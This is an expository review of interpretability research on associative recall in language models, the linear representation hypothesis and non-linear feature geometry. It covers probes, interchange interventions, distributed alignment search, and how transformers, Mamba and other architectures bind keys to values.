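# The Geometry of Associative Recall and Non-Linear Features in Language Models

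## What do associative recall and linear representation mean?

Associative recall is the ability to return an item when given the cue it was paired with. A language model does this when it has seen the name "Tim Rice" earlier in a text and later completes "Tim" with "Rice", or when it supplies the capital of a country that the text has not discussed. In both cases the information passes through the model's internal vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Researchers want to know how a network arranges those vectors so that each cue leads to its own item. They also disagree about whether the vectors always represent a concept as a straight direction or sometimes as a circle, a curve or a difference in size. Most of the work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal numbers.

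### The recall tasks

The usual laboratory test of associative recall is a short prompt. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", which the model should continue with 3. The prompt lists four pairs of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, often words or parts of words. The first token of each pair is the key and the second is the value. The final C is the query, which repeats a key without its value.

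The pairs change at random from prompt to prompt, so the network cannot memorise a fixed link between C and 3. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) also draw keys and values from one vocabulary, so that a token's identity gives no hint of its role. A network can still get this prompt right one time in four by outputting one of the listed values at random. In the test used in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), which has 26 possible values, this strategy scores 6.8%, while guessing among all 26 scores 3.8%. Only a score well above that of picking a listed value at random is evidence that the network has bound values to keys.

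For some years the single-query test was misleading. Gated convolutions, a family of models that replace attention with fixed filters and element-wise multiplication, solved it perfectly but trailed transformers on real text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models to find out why. Tokens that completed a two-token sequence already seen in the same passage made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average quality gap. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

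Their explanation was that the older test required only one recall, at a fixed position, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens, whereas ordinary text requires many recalls in one pass. They therefore defined multi-query associative recall, in which the model must check, for every token in the sequence, whether the same token occurred earlier and, if it did, output the token that followed it. With the four pairs above, the correct outputs for the queries C, A and D are 3, 2 and 1. They also increased the vocabulary to 8,192 tokens. *Memory by Design* (2026) still uses the same generator and vocabulary size, with 4 to 64 pairs per sequence.

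All of these tests concern recall from the prompt. A model can also recall from its weights, which are fixed by training, when the prompt contains the cue but not the answer. For example, Chris Olah of Anthropic notes in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the company's model Claude can answer questions about small San Francisco coffee shops and about which streets intersect. In running text the two sources are hard to tell apart, since a model may complete a common phrase either because it occurred a paragraph earlier or because it occurred millions of times in training. To separate them, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues excluded any two-token sequence that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data. This filter is rough, and they acknowledge that models also recall by paraphrase, which exact matching misses.

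### How networks keep earlier tokens available

A language model turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector, called a hidden state, at every position. A final linear map converts the last layer's hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Architectures differ mainly in how a hidden state gets information from earlier positions.

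A transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token. Its attention layers compute a query vector for the current token and score it against a key vector for each earlier one. They turn the scores into weights that add up to one, then use those weights to sum the earlier tokens' value vectors. Memory therefore grows with the length of the text, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The recall task uses "key", "value" and "query" differently, to refer to particular tokens in the prompt, whereas attention computes all three vectors for every token.

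A gated recurrent unit (GRU) carries a single state vector forward and partly overwrites it at each token. It computes a candidate vector *u* and a gate *z* with entries between 0 and 1, then sets the new state to (1 − *z*)·*h* + *z*·*u*, entry by entry, where *h* is the old state. Entries where *z* is near 0 stay almost unchanged.

State space models such as Mamba also carry a state of fixed size, but their update is linear in the state. The new state is *A* times the old state plus *B* times the current input. A second pair of matrices maps the state and the input to the output. In Mamba the matrices depend on the input, so the current token affects how much of the old state is kept.

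Many of these models also contain a short convolution, which replaces each token's vector with a learned mixture of that vector and those just before it. Mamba's convolution spans four tokens by default. At the 3 in the example prompt, the mixture can include some of the vector for the C before it.

### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a hidden state encodes, for instance that a word is plural or that a sentence is in French. The term is loosely defined. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. Defining a feature as any function of the input admits odd mixtures such as cat-plus-car, while defining it as any property a human can understand excludes properties humans don't yet understand. They tentatively chose a third definition, properties that a large enough network would reliably represent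 with a dedicated neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

In Elhage and colleagues' version of the linear representation hypothesis, each feature *i* has a direction *W*ᵢ. When features are active with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the hidden state is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + … The features may be complicated, non-linear functions of the text, but the hidden state must be a linear function of their strengths.

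The idea of linear representation is older than its name. Word vectors from the 2010s roughly obeyed the equation king − man + woman = queen, which suggested a common direction for gender. The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors, GloVe, scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. The name spread after 2022, and the survey counted 447 new papers using it in 2025 alone.

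A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. A network can use these to store more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at any moment. This is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed it in small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five and arranged their directions in a regular pentagon.

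This arrangement causes interference, the error that one stored item adds to the reading of another. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows that if two neighbours are both active with strength 1, projecting the state onto the first returns 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1. A non-linear step can remove much of the error. If only one feature is active, its two neighbours each have a false reading of 0.31 and the other two features have −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes all four false readings, but also reduces the true one from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this tradeoff for the toy models in general.

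The scheme fails when too many features are active at once. If two non-neighbouring features, 144° apart, are both active, each has a readout of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a readout of 0.62.

Storing a feature as a direction and reading it back with a linear operation are therefore different requirements, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats them separately. Its main result is that even a network that must meet both can store a number of features that grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

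### Two claims, each in a strong and a weak version

Elhage and colleagues' formula combines two ideas, which has caused much later confusion. Olah, who co-wrote it, separated them in 2024. The first, which he calls mathematical linearity, is that hidden states are sums of feature vectors, and a more intense feature has a longer vector. The second is that each feature has one dimension, so only its strength along a single direction varies. He regards the first as the deeper claim because most interpretability methods could adapt to features with several dimensions but would need rethinking if hidden states were not sums.

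Either claim can hold without the other. A feature that occupies a whole plane violates the second claim, but its vector may still add to the others in the ordinary way. Conversely, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports features that lie along single directions but encode a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. For such a feature, zero is a value like any other and doubling does not mean "more of the same", so it may break the scaling rule while satisfying the one-direction rule. The paper also notes that the field has no consensus on the right formulation.

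The other division concerns scope. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak version, on which some features have linear directions, from a strong version, on which all do. He judged the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, arguing that finding many directions is little evidence about whether anything else is present. The difference matters for facts stored in the weights. Olah reasoned roughly that if every piece of knowledge needs its own direction, Claude's knowledge of coffee shops implies an enormous number of directions that nobody has found yet. Smith replied that knowledge can also be tacit. A chess program may move its knights correctly through many small dispositions, with no internal vector that stands for the rule. Smith later thought he should have dropped the hedge from his title, and judged that the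 strong view had become much less common.

An advantage of the strong version is that one counterexample can refute it, at least if "all" is meant literally. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the wording "all or the vast majority", which a few exceptions would not refute. Lee and colleagues point out that almost no result could refute the weak version, and that a direction for gender in one model is no evidence of a direction for another feature, or for gender in another model.

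Their remedy is to tie every claim to a particular model, layer, feature definition and test set. Results from a network trained on records of the board game Othello show why the feature definition matters. Linear probes of its hidden states correctly identified whether a square held a black or a white piece only 62–75% of the time. Probes of the same network for whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent were right 99% of the time at the fourth layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but it leaves open which settings those are.

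### Three things that "non-linear" can mean

Papers that report non-linear features do not all report the same thing, and the differences decide which claim is under threat.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, if independent, reduce to two one-dimensional features. Dog breeds also reduce to one-dimensional features if each breed has its own axis and only one breed is present at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it this way, and it then needs its whole subspace. Such a feature can fill a region instead of following a line. For example, the probabilities of three outcomes must add up to one, so their possible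 values fill a triangle. Engels and colleagues describe the features they found as linear in the sense that a small linear subspace contains them, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

If a concept varies smoothly, its vectors may trace **a curve or surface inside such a subspace**, which researchers call a feature manifold. The standard example is the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The circle is irreducible because, however the axes are rotated, fixing one coordinate narrows the other to two possible values. It can still follow the rule that states are sums. According to Olah, the rule requires each point on a curve to become a ray as its intensity grows, so that the whole curve shrinks towards a common zero point as intensity falls, and changes of meaning are changes of angle. Researchers disagree about whether such curves count against the linear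 representation hypothesis.

In the third case, several items share the same directions and differ only in the scale of their vectors. This is called a magnitude code, or onion representation. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found one in small GRUs, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which no linear subspace holds one item and nothing else.

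A state with two numbers is enough to compare three ways of recording whether the digits 2 and 3 are present. The first gives each digit its own direction. The second spaces the ten digits evenly around a circle, 36° apart, with 0 at 0°. The third uses a single direction at two scales.

| Digits present | Separate directions | Points on a circle | One direction, two scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
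| 2 only | (1, 0) | (0.31, 0.95) | (1, 0) |
| 3 only | (0, 1) | (−0.31, 0.95) | (0.1, 0) |
| both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.90) | (1.1, 0) |

With separate directions, you can read whether 2 is present from the first number and whether 3 is present from the second, and neither reading depends on the other.

On the circle, both numbers are needed to identify a digit, because 2 and 3 share the second number (0.95) and 2 and 8 share the first (0.31). A projection still works as long as only one digit is present at a time. Along the direction for 2, the state for 2 has a value of 1, while the states for its neighbours, 1 and 3, have a value of 0.81. The circle is useful for counting because a turn of 36° takes any digit to the next one. However, one plane is not enough to store two digits at once, since the vectors for 0 and 5 add up to (0, 0), which is also the state of an empty memory. Two digits would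 need two planes.

In the last column both digits lie on the same line. The digit 2 is easy to detect, because the first number exceeds 0.5 exactly when 2 is present. No threshold works for 3, because the four possible states in increasing order are 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1, and 3 is present only in the second and fourth. Detecting 3 requires deciding whether 2 is present, subtracting 1 if it is, and then checking what remains. This code also needs more precision, since an error of 0.1 in the state can hide the 3 completely but would do little harm in the other two codes.

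### Why recall and feature geometry meet

After reading "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", a recurrent network can answer queries only from its fixed-size state, which must hold the four values and the key each belongs to. Recall therefore requires a network to keep many items distinct within one vector, and it can arrange them there in different geometric ways. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. A network that gave each combination of token and position its own direction would need 270 directions (the paper gives 300), but the network they examined for this point had 64 dimensions.

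Transformers have a milder form of the same problem, because they keep a vector for each token and no single state has to contain the whole list. But on the usual account, the vector at the 3 must carry both the 3 and the fact that C came before it, so that the model can find the 3 when C appears again.

A model's width strongly affects what recall experiments can show. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that two-layer gated convolutions needed a width at least equal to the sequence length to pass 90% accuracy on multi-query recall, while attention with a width of 64 succeeded at every length they tried. Part of the wider gap between recurrent models and attention came from training, because Okpekpe and Orvieto got Mamba to solve the task at sequence lengths well above its width by searching more finely over learning rates. The recurrent models in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State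 Recurrences* all succeeded at width 128 and differed only when the researchers cut the width to 32.

A larger memory improves retrieval only up to a point, however. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simpler kind of memory, which stores pairs by adding them into one compressed table. The paper derived a ceiling on retrieval quality that depends on the similarity of the stored keys and, to some extent, of the values. Only a different representation can raise this ceiling. The tests used synthetic data and images, not language models.

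The most common tools for studying hidden states assume that concepts are encoded as directions. A linear probe reads a concept by projecting the state onto a learned direction, a steering vector adds a direction to the state to change the output, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites the state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Csordás and colleagues warn that a field relying on such methods will find only the encodings that the linear representation hypothesis allows.

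## How can one find out which geometry a model uses?

A hidden state can contain information that the network never uses. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of claim that researchers often conflate. A claim about formation is that the input produces a hidden state that contains the feature in a certain form, which an outside observer can decode. A claim about use is that the later layers depend on the feature in that form to produce the output. Evidence for formation is much easier to get than evidence for use.

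### Probes and the choice of feature

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a feature from a hidden state. Researchers freeze the network, collect its hidden states on many inputs and train the classifier on them. A linear probe only projects the state onto learned directions, so it succeeds only if flat boundaries separate the classes. A non-linear probe has an extra layer and can learn curved boundaries. If the non-linear probe succeeds where the linear one fails, the network may encode the feature non-linearly, but this result alone does not prove it.

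The Othello network shows why this inference is unreliable. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without access to the board or the rules. Non-linear probes recovered the board from its hidden states, but linear probes performed poorly.

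In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same network but changed the labels to "mine" (a disc of the player about to move), "yours" and "empty". The table gives the accuracy in percent at four of the eight layers, which they number from 0 to 7.

| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
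| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.4 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37.0 | 35.1 | 34.8 | 34.5 |

Always guessing the most likely content of a square at a given move is 61.8% accurate, so the linear probe for black and white pieces at layer 0 had learned almost nothing. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical figures for probes that label pieces as "mine" and "yours".

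An example with two numbers shows how both results can hold at once. Let the first number be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and the second be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when the two numbers have the same sign, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white when they differ, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the black points from the white ones, but a non-linear probe can multiply the two numbers to get the colour. The non-linear probe therefore succeeded because it could compute the colour itself. A failed linear probe is evidence only against a linear representation of the feature as the researcher defined it.

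A network may not use the information that an accurate probe finds, so Nanda and colleagues also edited the hidden states. To flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the hidden state at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the unedited network averaged 2.72 errors per position relative to the altered board, and the edited one averaged 0.10. The older method, gradient descent on the states through a non-linear probe, resulted in 0.12. The linear directions therefore affect the network's moves as their labels would lead one to expect.

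The board directions do not explain the whole network. From about move 30, legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has a second, simpler way to find legal moves late in the game. But edits to the board directions still worked at that stage, with an average of 0.11 errors.

### Restoring one hidden state in a recall prompt

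An interchange intervention replaces part of a hidden state with the value that part takes on another input. One can apply it to the recall prompt "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the right answer is 3.

1. Run the model on the prompt, save its hidden states and note the probability it gives to 3.
2. Corrupt the key. Replace the first C with another key, for example B, so that the prompt reads "A 2 B 3 F 9 D 1 C". Nothing links C to 3 any more, and the probability of 3 should collapse.
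3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one position overwrite the hidden state with the one saved in step 1. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Note the probability of 3 again. If it recovers, the restored state carried the link between C and 3, and the later layers used it.

In their 2025 comparison of architectures, Arora and colleagues ran this test on prompts with 32 pairs and restored states at the input to the second layer. Their attention model with a width of 256 gave the right answer a probability of 100% on intact prompts and 4.8% on corrupted ones. Restoring the state at the value brought the probability back to 100%, while restoring the state at the key (5.3%) or the query (4.3%) didn't help. By the second layer, this model had therefore copied the key's identity to the position of its value, which not every architecture does.

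The method has no learned parameters, so it cannot succeed by overfitting. But it cannot show which geometry the model uses, because it moves the whole vector at once and would recover the answer equally well whether the key were a direction, a point on a circle or a vector of a particular length.

### Distributed alignment search

To learn how a state is arranged, one has to change only part of it. If the key C has its own subspace in the state at the token 3, it should be possible to swap the key without changing the value. But subspaces need not line up with individual neurons, so one doesn't know in advance which part of the state to swap.

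Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns the cut by gradient descent. It takes a base input with hidden state *h*ᵦ and a source input with hidden state *h*ₛ, and it computes a new state

*h*′ = *R*ᵀ[(*I* − Π)*R* *h*ᵦ + Π*R* *h*ₛ].

Here *R* is a learned rotation of the *d*-dimensional state, *Rᵀ* undoes it, *I* is the identity matrix, and Π is a diagonal matrix with ones in *k* chosen places and zeros elsewhere. The formula rotates both states, takes the *k* chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back.

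Suppose a network encodes one variable as the sum of two neurons and another as their difference. The base state is (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2, and the source state is (2, 4), with sum 6 and difference −2. Copying the first neuron from source to base gives (2, 1), which has neither the source's sum nor the base's difference. If *R* turns the axes by 45°, the first new coordinate is proportional to the sum. Copying that coordinate instead and rotating back gives (4, 2), which has the source's sum of 6 and the base's difference of 2.

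The learning signal comes from an algorithm that the researcher has guessed. For recall, the algorithm might keep a variable for "the key that came before this value". The researcher takes the intact prompt as the base and the prompt with B as the source, and swaps that variable at the position of the 3. Under the algorithm, a final B should now return 3 and a final C should not. Training adjusts only *R*, not the network, until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on new pairs of inputs after which the network and the algorithm agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 on every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

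The researcher chooses *k* beforehand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this choice by learning a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate. There is usually also a leftover block for activity unrelated to the variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls this block the "behavioral null-space".

Even a perfect alignment score can be misleading. The original experiments found perfect alignments for two variables, equality between two items and lexical entailment, which is a relation between the meanings of two words. But the entailment representation split into separate representations of word identity, so the network might have stored only the words, not the relation. The equality representation did not split in this way.

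A good score also does not show what shape the states form. With *k* = 2, the swap transfers a whole plane, so it works equally well whether the states in that plane form a circle or vary freely along two directions. A bad score can mean that the network does not compute the variable, or that it encodes the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, such as a magnitude code.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

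One can avoid such a failure by replacing the rotation with a more flexible map. The method applies an invertible function φ to both states, swaps a block of coordinates and applies the inverse. This can capture magnitude codes and curves, but if φ can be any invertible function, the method is too flexible to show which algorithm a network uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it, some φ aligns the two under fairly mild assumptions.

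Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs give the same hidden state at any layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each step of the algorithm a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
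- The network solves the task.

Only swaps whose replacement values come from real inputs count.

The proof builds φ as a kind of lookup table. Real inputs produce only countably many hidden states in a continuous space, so φ can give each state new coordinates, any one of which identifies it completely. After a swap, the mixed vector therefore still identifies its base and source, which determine the output that the algorithm prescribes. Uncountably many hidden states lead to that output, and real inputs occupy only countably many of them, so the inverse of φ can always send the mixed vector to an unused one, and the network gives the "right" answer.

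In such a construction, φ performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. An algorithm that recalls a value by first sorting the keys alphabetically would align with the network as well as one that copies the value directly. Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting, and they stress that the theorem proves only that φ exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

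Their experiments tested what training finds in practice, comparing rotations with reversible neural networks of varying size and scoring both on held-out examples. In one task, a small three-layer network takes four vectors and decides whether the first two and the last two either both match or both differ. With rotations, the score for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible map, the score was close to perfect at every layer. The map exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights, though that was the best of five runs and guessing gives 50%.

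The second task used open language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with untrained models of every size, scoring 100%. They also aligned it, though less well, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every checkpoint from the start of training.

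The theorem has limits in practice. One algorithm for the matching task copies the first vector and computes the answer from the copy, and every map, even the largest, scored about 50% on it. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the same type of map scored over 99% on those examples, which suggests that such maps were too small for the function the proof requires.

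Researchers need non-linear maps to discover non-linear codes, but if the maps are unrestricted, they can find any code, even one the model doesn't use. A successful non-linear intervention is therefore weak evidence by itself of which geometry the model uses.

### Which safeguards work

The most common reply is to restrict the map, and one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports it. They trained small networks to compute a logical formula by one of two equivalent algorithms, so they knew which algorithm was correct. With rotations, the correct algorithm scored almost perfectly and the wrong one scored about 75%, or about 65% when they reversed the roles. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly. However, this test favours rotations because the training procedure forced the variables into fixed groups of neurons. It shows that linear maps can tell algorithms apart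 when the code is linear, but whether most networks use a linear code is still in question.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) stated that nobody then knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The lack of known examples was only weak evidence for linearity, because researchers had rarely used non-linear tools to look for them.

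Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that encodes the grammatical gender of the subject but is not connected to anything downstream. A direction elsewhere in the state controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A rotation can combine the neuron with this direction.

Suppose the idle neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" should both continue with "is", and their states are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). If you replace the sum of the first state's two numbers with the second state's sum, but keep the first state's difference, you get (0, 1). The verb changes to "are", as though gender controlled grammatical number.

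In this example, the unmodified network's output reveals that the feature is false, because the network continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", which the supposed algorithm fails to predict. A false feature that agreed with the network's ordinary outputs would be harder to detect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found such features in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

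Testing on held-out data helps if the data is different enough from the training set. The near-perfect scores on Pythia came from new sentences that contained names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues used separate names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model and still scored perfectly on the trained one. The earlier success on the untrained model therefore probably depended on memorised names. But new inputs do not rule out a wrong algorithm. In the logical-formula experiment, the test vectors were random and almost never repeated, yet both algorithms still passed the test with non-linear maps.

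Untrained controls take little effort and should be routine. In the Othello table, the linear probe's score of 35% on the untrained model makes it implausible that the probe computes the board by itself. On Pythia, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the eight-layer map's score stayed at the top of the range throughout. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear representation but that they cannot justify the inclination formally. They also found that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may also have learned part of the task.

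The same issue came up in the older debate over probes. Researchers proposed measuring a probe's capacity to memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or penalising it for the length of its description, but they did not agree on any one of these.

The remaining reply is to fit fewer parameters. A rotation of a 512-dimensional state has 130,816 free parameters, and the search tunes all of them to change the output. Nanda and colleagues' edit uses one 512-number direction per square and state, plus a scaling factor. More importantly, the direction came from a probe trained to read the board, not to change the moves. A search over outputs can combine an unrelated reading direction with an effective steering direction, as in the gender example, but a probe trained without access to the outputs cannot be optimized to do this. This approach requires a good guess about the feature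 and its form, and it would have failed if the probe had been trained to label pieces as black or white.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also recommends assigning non-overlapping parts of the state to different variables, penalising maps in the score if they ignore real causal influence, and changing several variables at once to expose interactions that single swaps miss. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

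### Why perpendicular directions prove little

Some arguments about geometry rely on angles instead of interventions. They infer that a network keeps two concepts apart from the fact that the concepts' directions are perpendicular. Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that in a Llama 2 model, the directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and the switch from English to French, are perpendicular under a suitable measure of angle. Lee and colleagues describe how this argument weakened when later work found that random concepts look almost as perpendicular.

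High dimension alone can cause this. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors of *d* numbers is typically around 1/√*d*. For *d* = 4,096, that is about 0.016, which puts the angle within one degree of 90°.

Whitening, a common preprocessing step, has a similar effect. It rescales the space so that the data vary equally in all directions. Suppose the first coordinate varies ten times as much as the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are about 11° apart. Whitening divides the first coordinate by ten, so the vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90° apart, although the concepts they represent have not changed.

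A control can mislead when arithmetic alone determines its result. A follow-up paper from Park's group reported that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal", as one might expect if the model builds the narrower concept on top of the broader one. The perpendicularity disappears when a random vector *r* replaces the vector for "animal". But if *m* is the vector for "mammal", then (*m* − *r*)·*r* equals *m*·*r* − |*r*|². In high dimensions *m*·*r* is close to zero, which leaves −|*r*|², and that is never zero. The control would therefore fail whether or not the model represents hierarchy this way, so its failure does not support the claim.

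### What a testable claim contains

Lee and colleagues formalize their requirement that anyone making a claim specify the model, layer, feature and test data. Specifying the feature includes choosing a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented at that layer if, for some matrix *W* and vector *b*, *Wh* + *b* predicts it with an average loss of at most ε. To make the stronger claim that the model uses this representation, one must also specify an intervention and show that it changes the output as predicted.

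The Othello result fits this scheme. With a tolerance of 1% errors, "mine, yours or empty" is linearly represented at layer 4 on the test games, while "black, white or empty" is not, and edits to the board give evidence that the model uses this representation. A claim that "the board is linear" is too vague to check. Such a claim needs to name the layer because the theorems that predict linear structure apply to the last layer, while experiments find it most clearly in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

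The scheme is designed for linear claims, but one can extend it to any geometry. Methods that search for shapes without a prior guess, such as clustering the vectors of a sparse autoencoder, can supply candidates. To show that a model uses a candidate shape, a study would need most of the following:

- A probe for the shape works on held-out data and does much better than the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.
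- An intervention based on the shape changes the output as the shape predicts, including in cases where a rival shape predicts something else. If the days of the week form a circle that the model computes with, turning the state for Sunday by one step should produce Monday.
- The intervention has few fitted parameters, or it still works on keys, values or names that were absent from the fitting data.
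- The same method rejects a wrong algorithm in a network whose algorithm is known.
- The altered states resemble states that the network reaches by itself, and outputs that do not depend on the feature stay the same.

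## Where do different architectures join a key to its value?

To answer a recall query, a network must record that C and 3 belong together and find that record when C appears again. The attention model in the restoration test above stored the record at the value. Arora and colleagues ran the same test on six other architectures, and of those that learned the task, only one also stored the record at the value.

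### Seven architectures on one task

Arora and colleagues trained all the models, each with two layers, from scratch on 100,032 prompts. Each prompt contained 32 key-value pairs and one query, with keys and values from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Besides attention and Mamba, they tested five designs that avoid the quadratic growth of attention's compute with sequence length. DeltaNet is a recurrent model that erases what its state holds for a key before it writes a new value. Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention that takes less compute and can run with a fixed-size state. H3, Hyena and BaseConv are gated convolutions, which use filters in place of attention.

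They trained each design at five widths from 16 to 256 and kept the best result from a range of learning rates. The table gives the probability, in percent, that the width-256 models assigned to the right value. The last three columns give this probability after restoring one hidden state at the input to the second layer. Guessing among the 32 listed values would give about 3%.

| Architecture | Intact prompt | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
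|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention reached 100% at width 32, where Based scored 92.0%, Mamba 74.4% and DeltaNet 66.7%. Based peaked at 98.9% at width 128. DeltaNet scored 85.3% at width 64, 55.5% at 128 and 84.8% at 256. Extra width should not make recall harder, so some of these numbers probably reflect how well training went rather than what the architecture can do.

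The restoration columns mean little for BaseConv and H3, which never learned the task. BaseConv did almost as well with the key corrupted as with the prompt intact, so it was not using the key-value pair. The other five architectures fall into two clear groups.

### Induction and direct retrieval

Attention and Based use induction, which writes the key into the value's position and fetches the value later. In a two-layer transformer that reads "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", it works as follows:

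1. In the first layer, attention at each position copies the identity of the previous token. The hidden state at the 3 now encodes both "3" and "preceded by C".
2. In the second layer, the query vector at the final C matches the key vectors of positions that encode "preceded by C", so most of the attention weight goes to the 3.
3. Attention copies the identity of the 3 to the last position, and the output map gives 3 the highest score.

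The two steps need two layers because an attention layer computes all its key vectors before it moves any information. In a single layer, the key vector at the 3 cannot yet contain the C. One-layer attention models failed the task, and Okpekpe and Orvieto found that widening them to 2,048 dimensions did not help. The copying step also needs position information to identify the previous token. When Arora and colleagues removed this information from their two-layer attention model, its accuracy fell from 100% to 5.6%.

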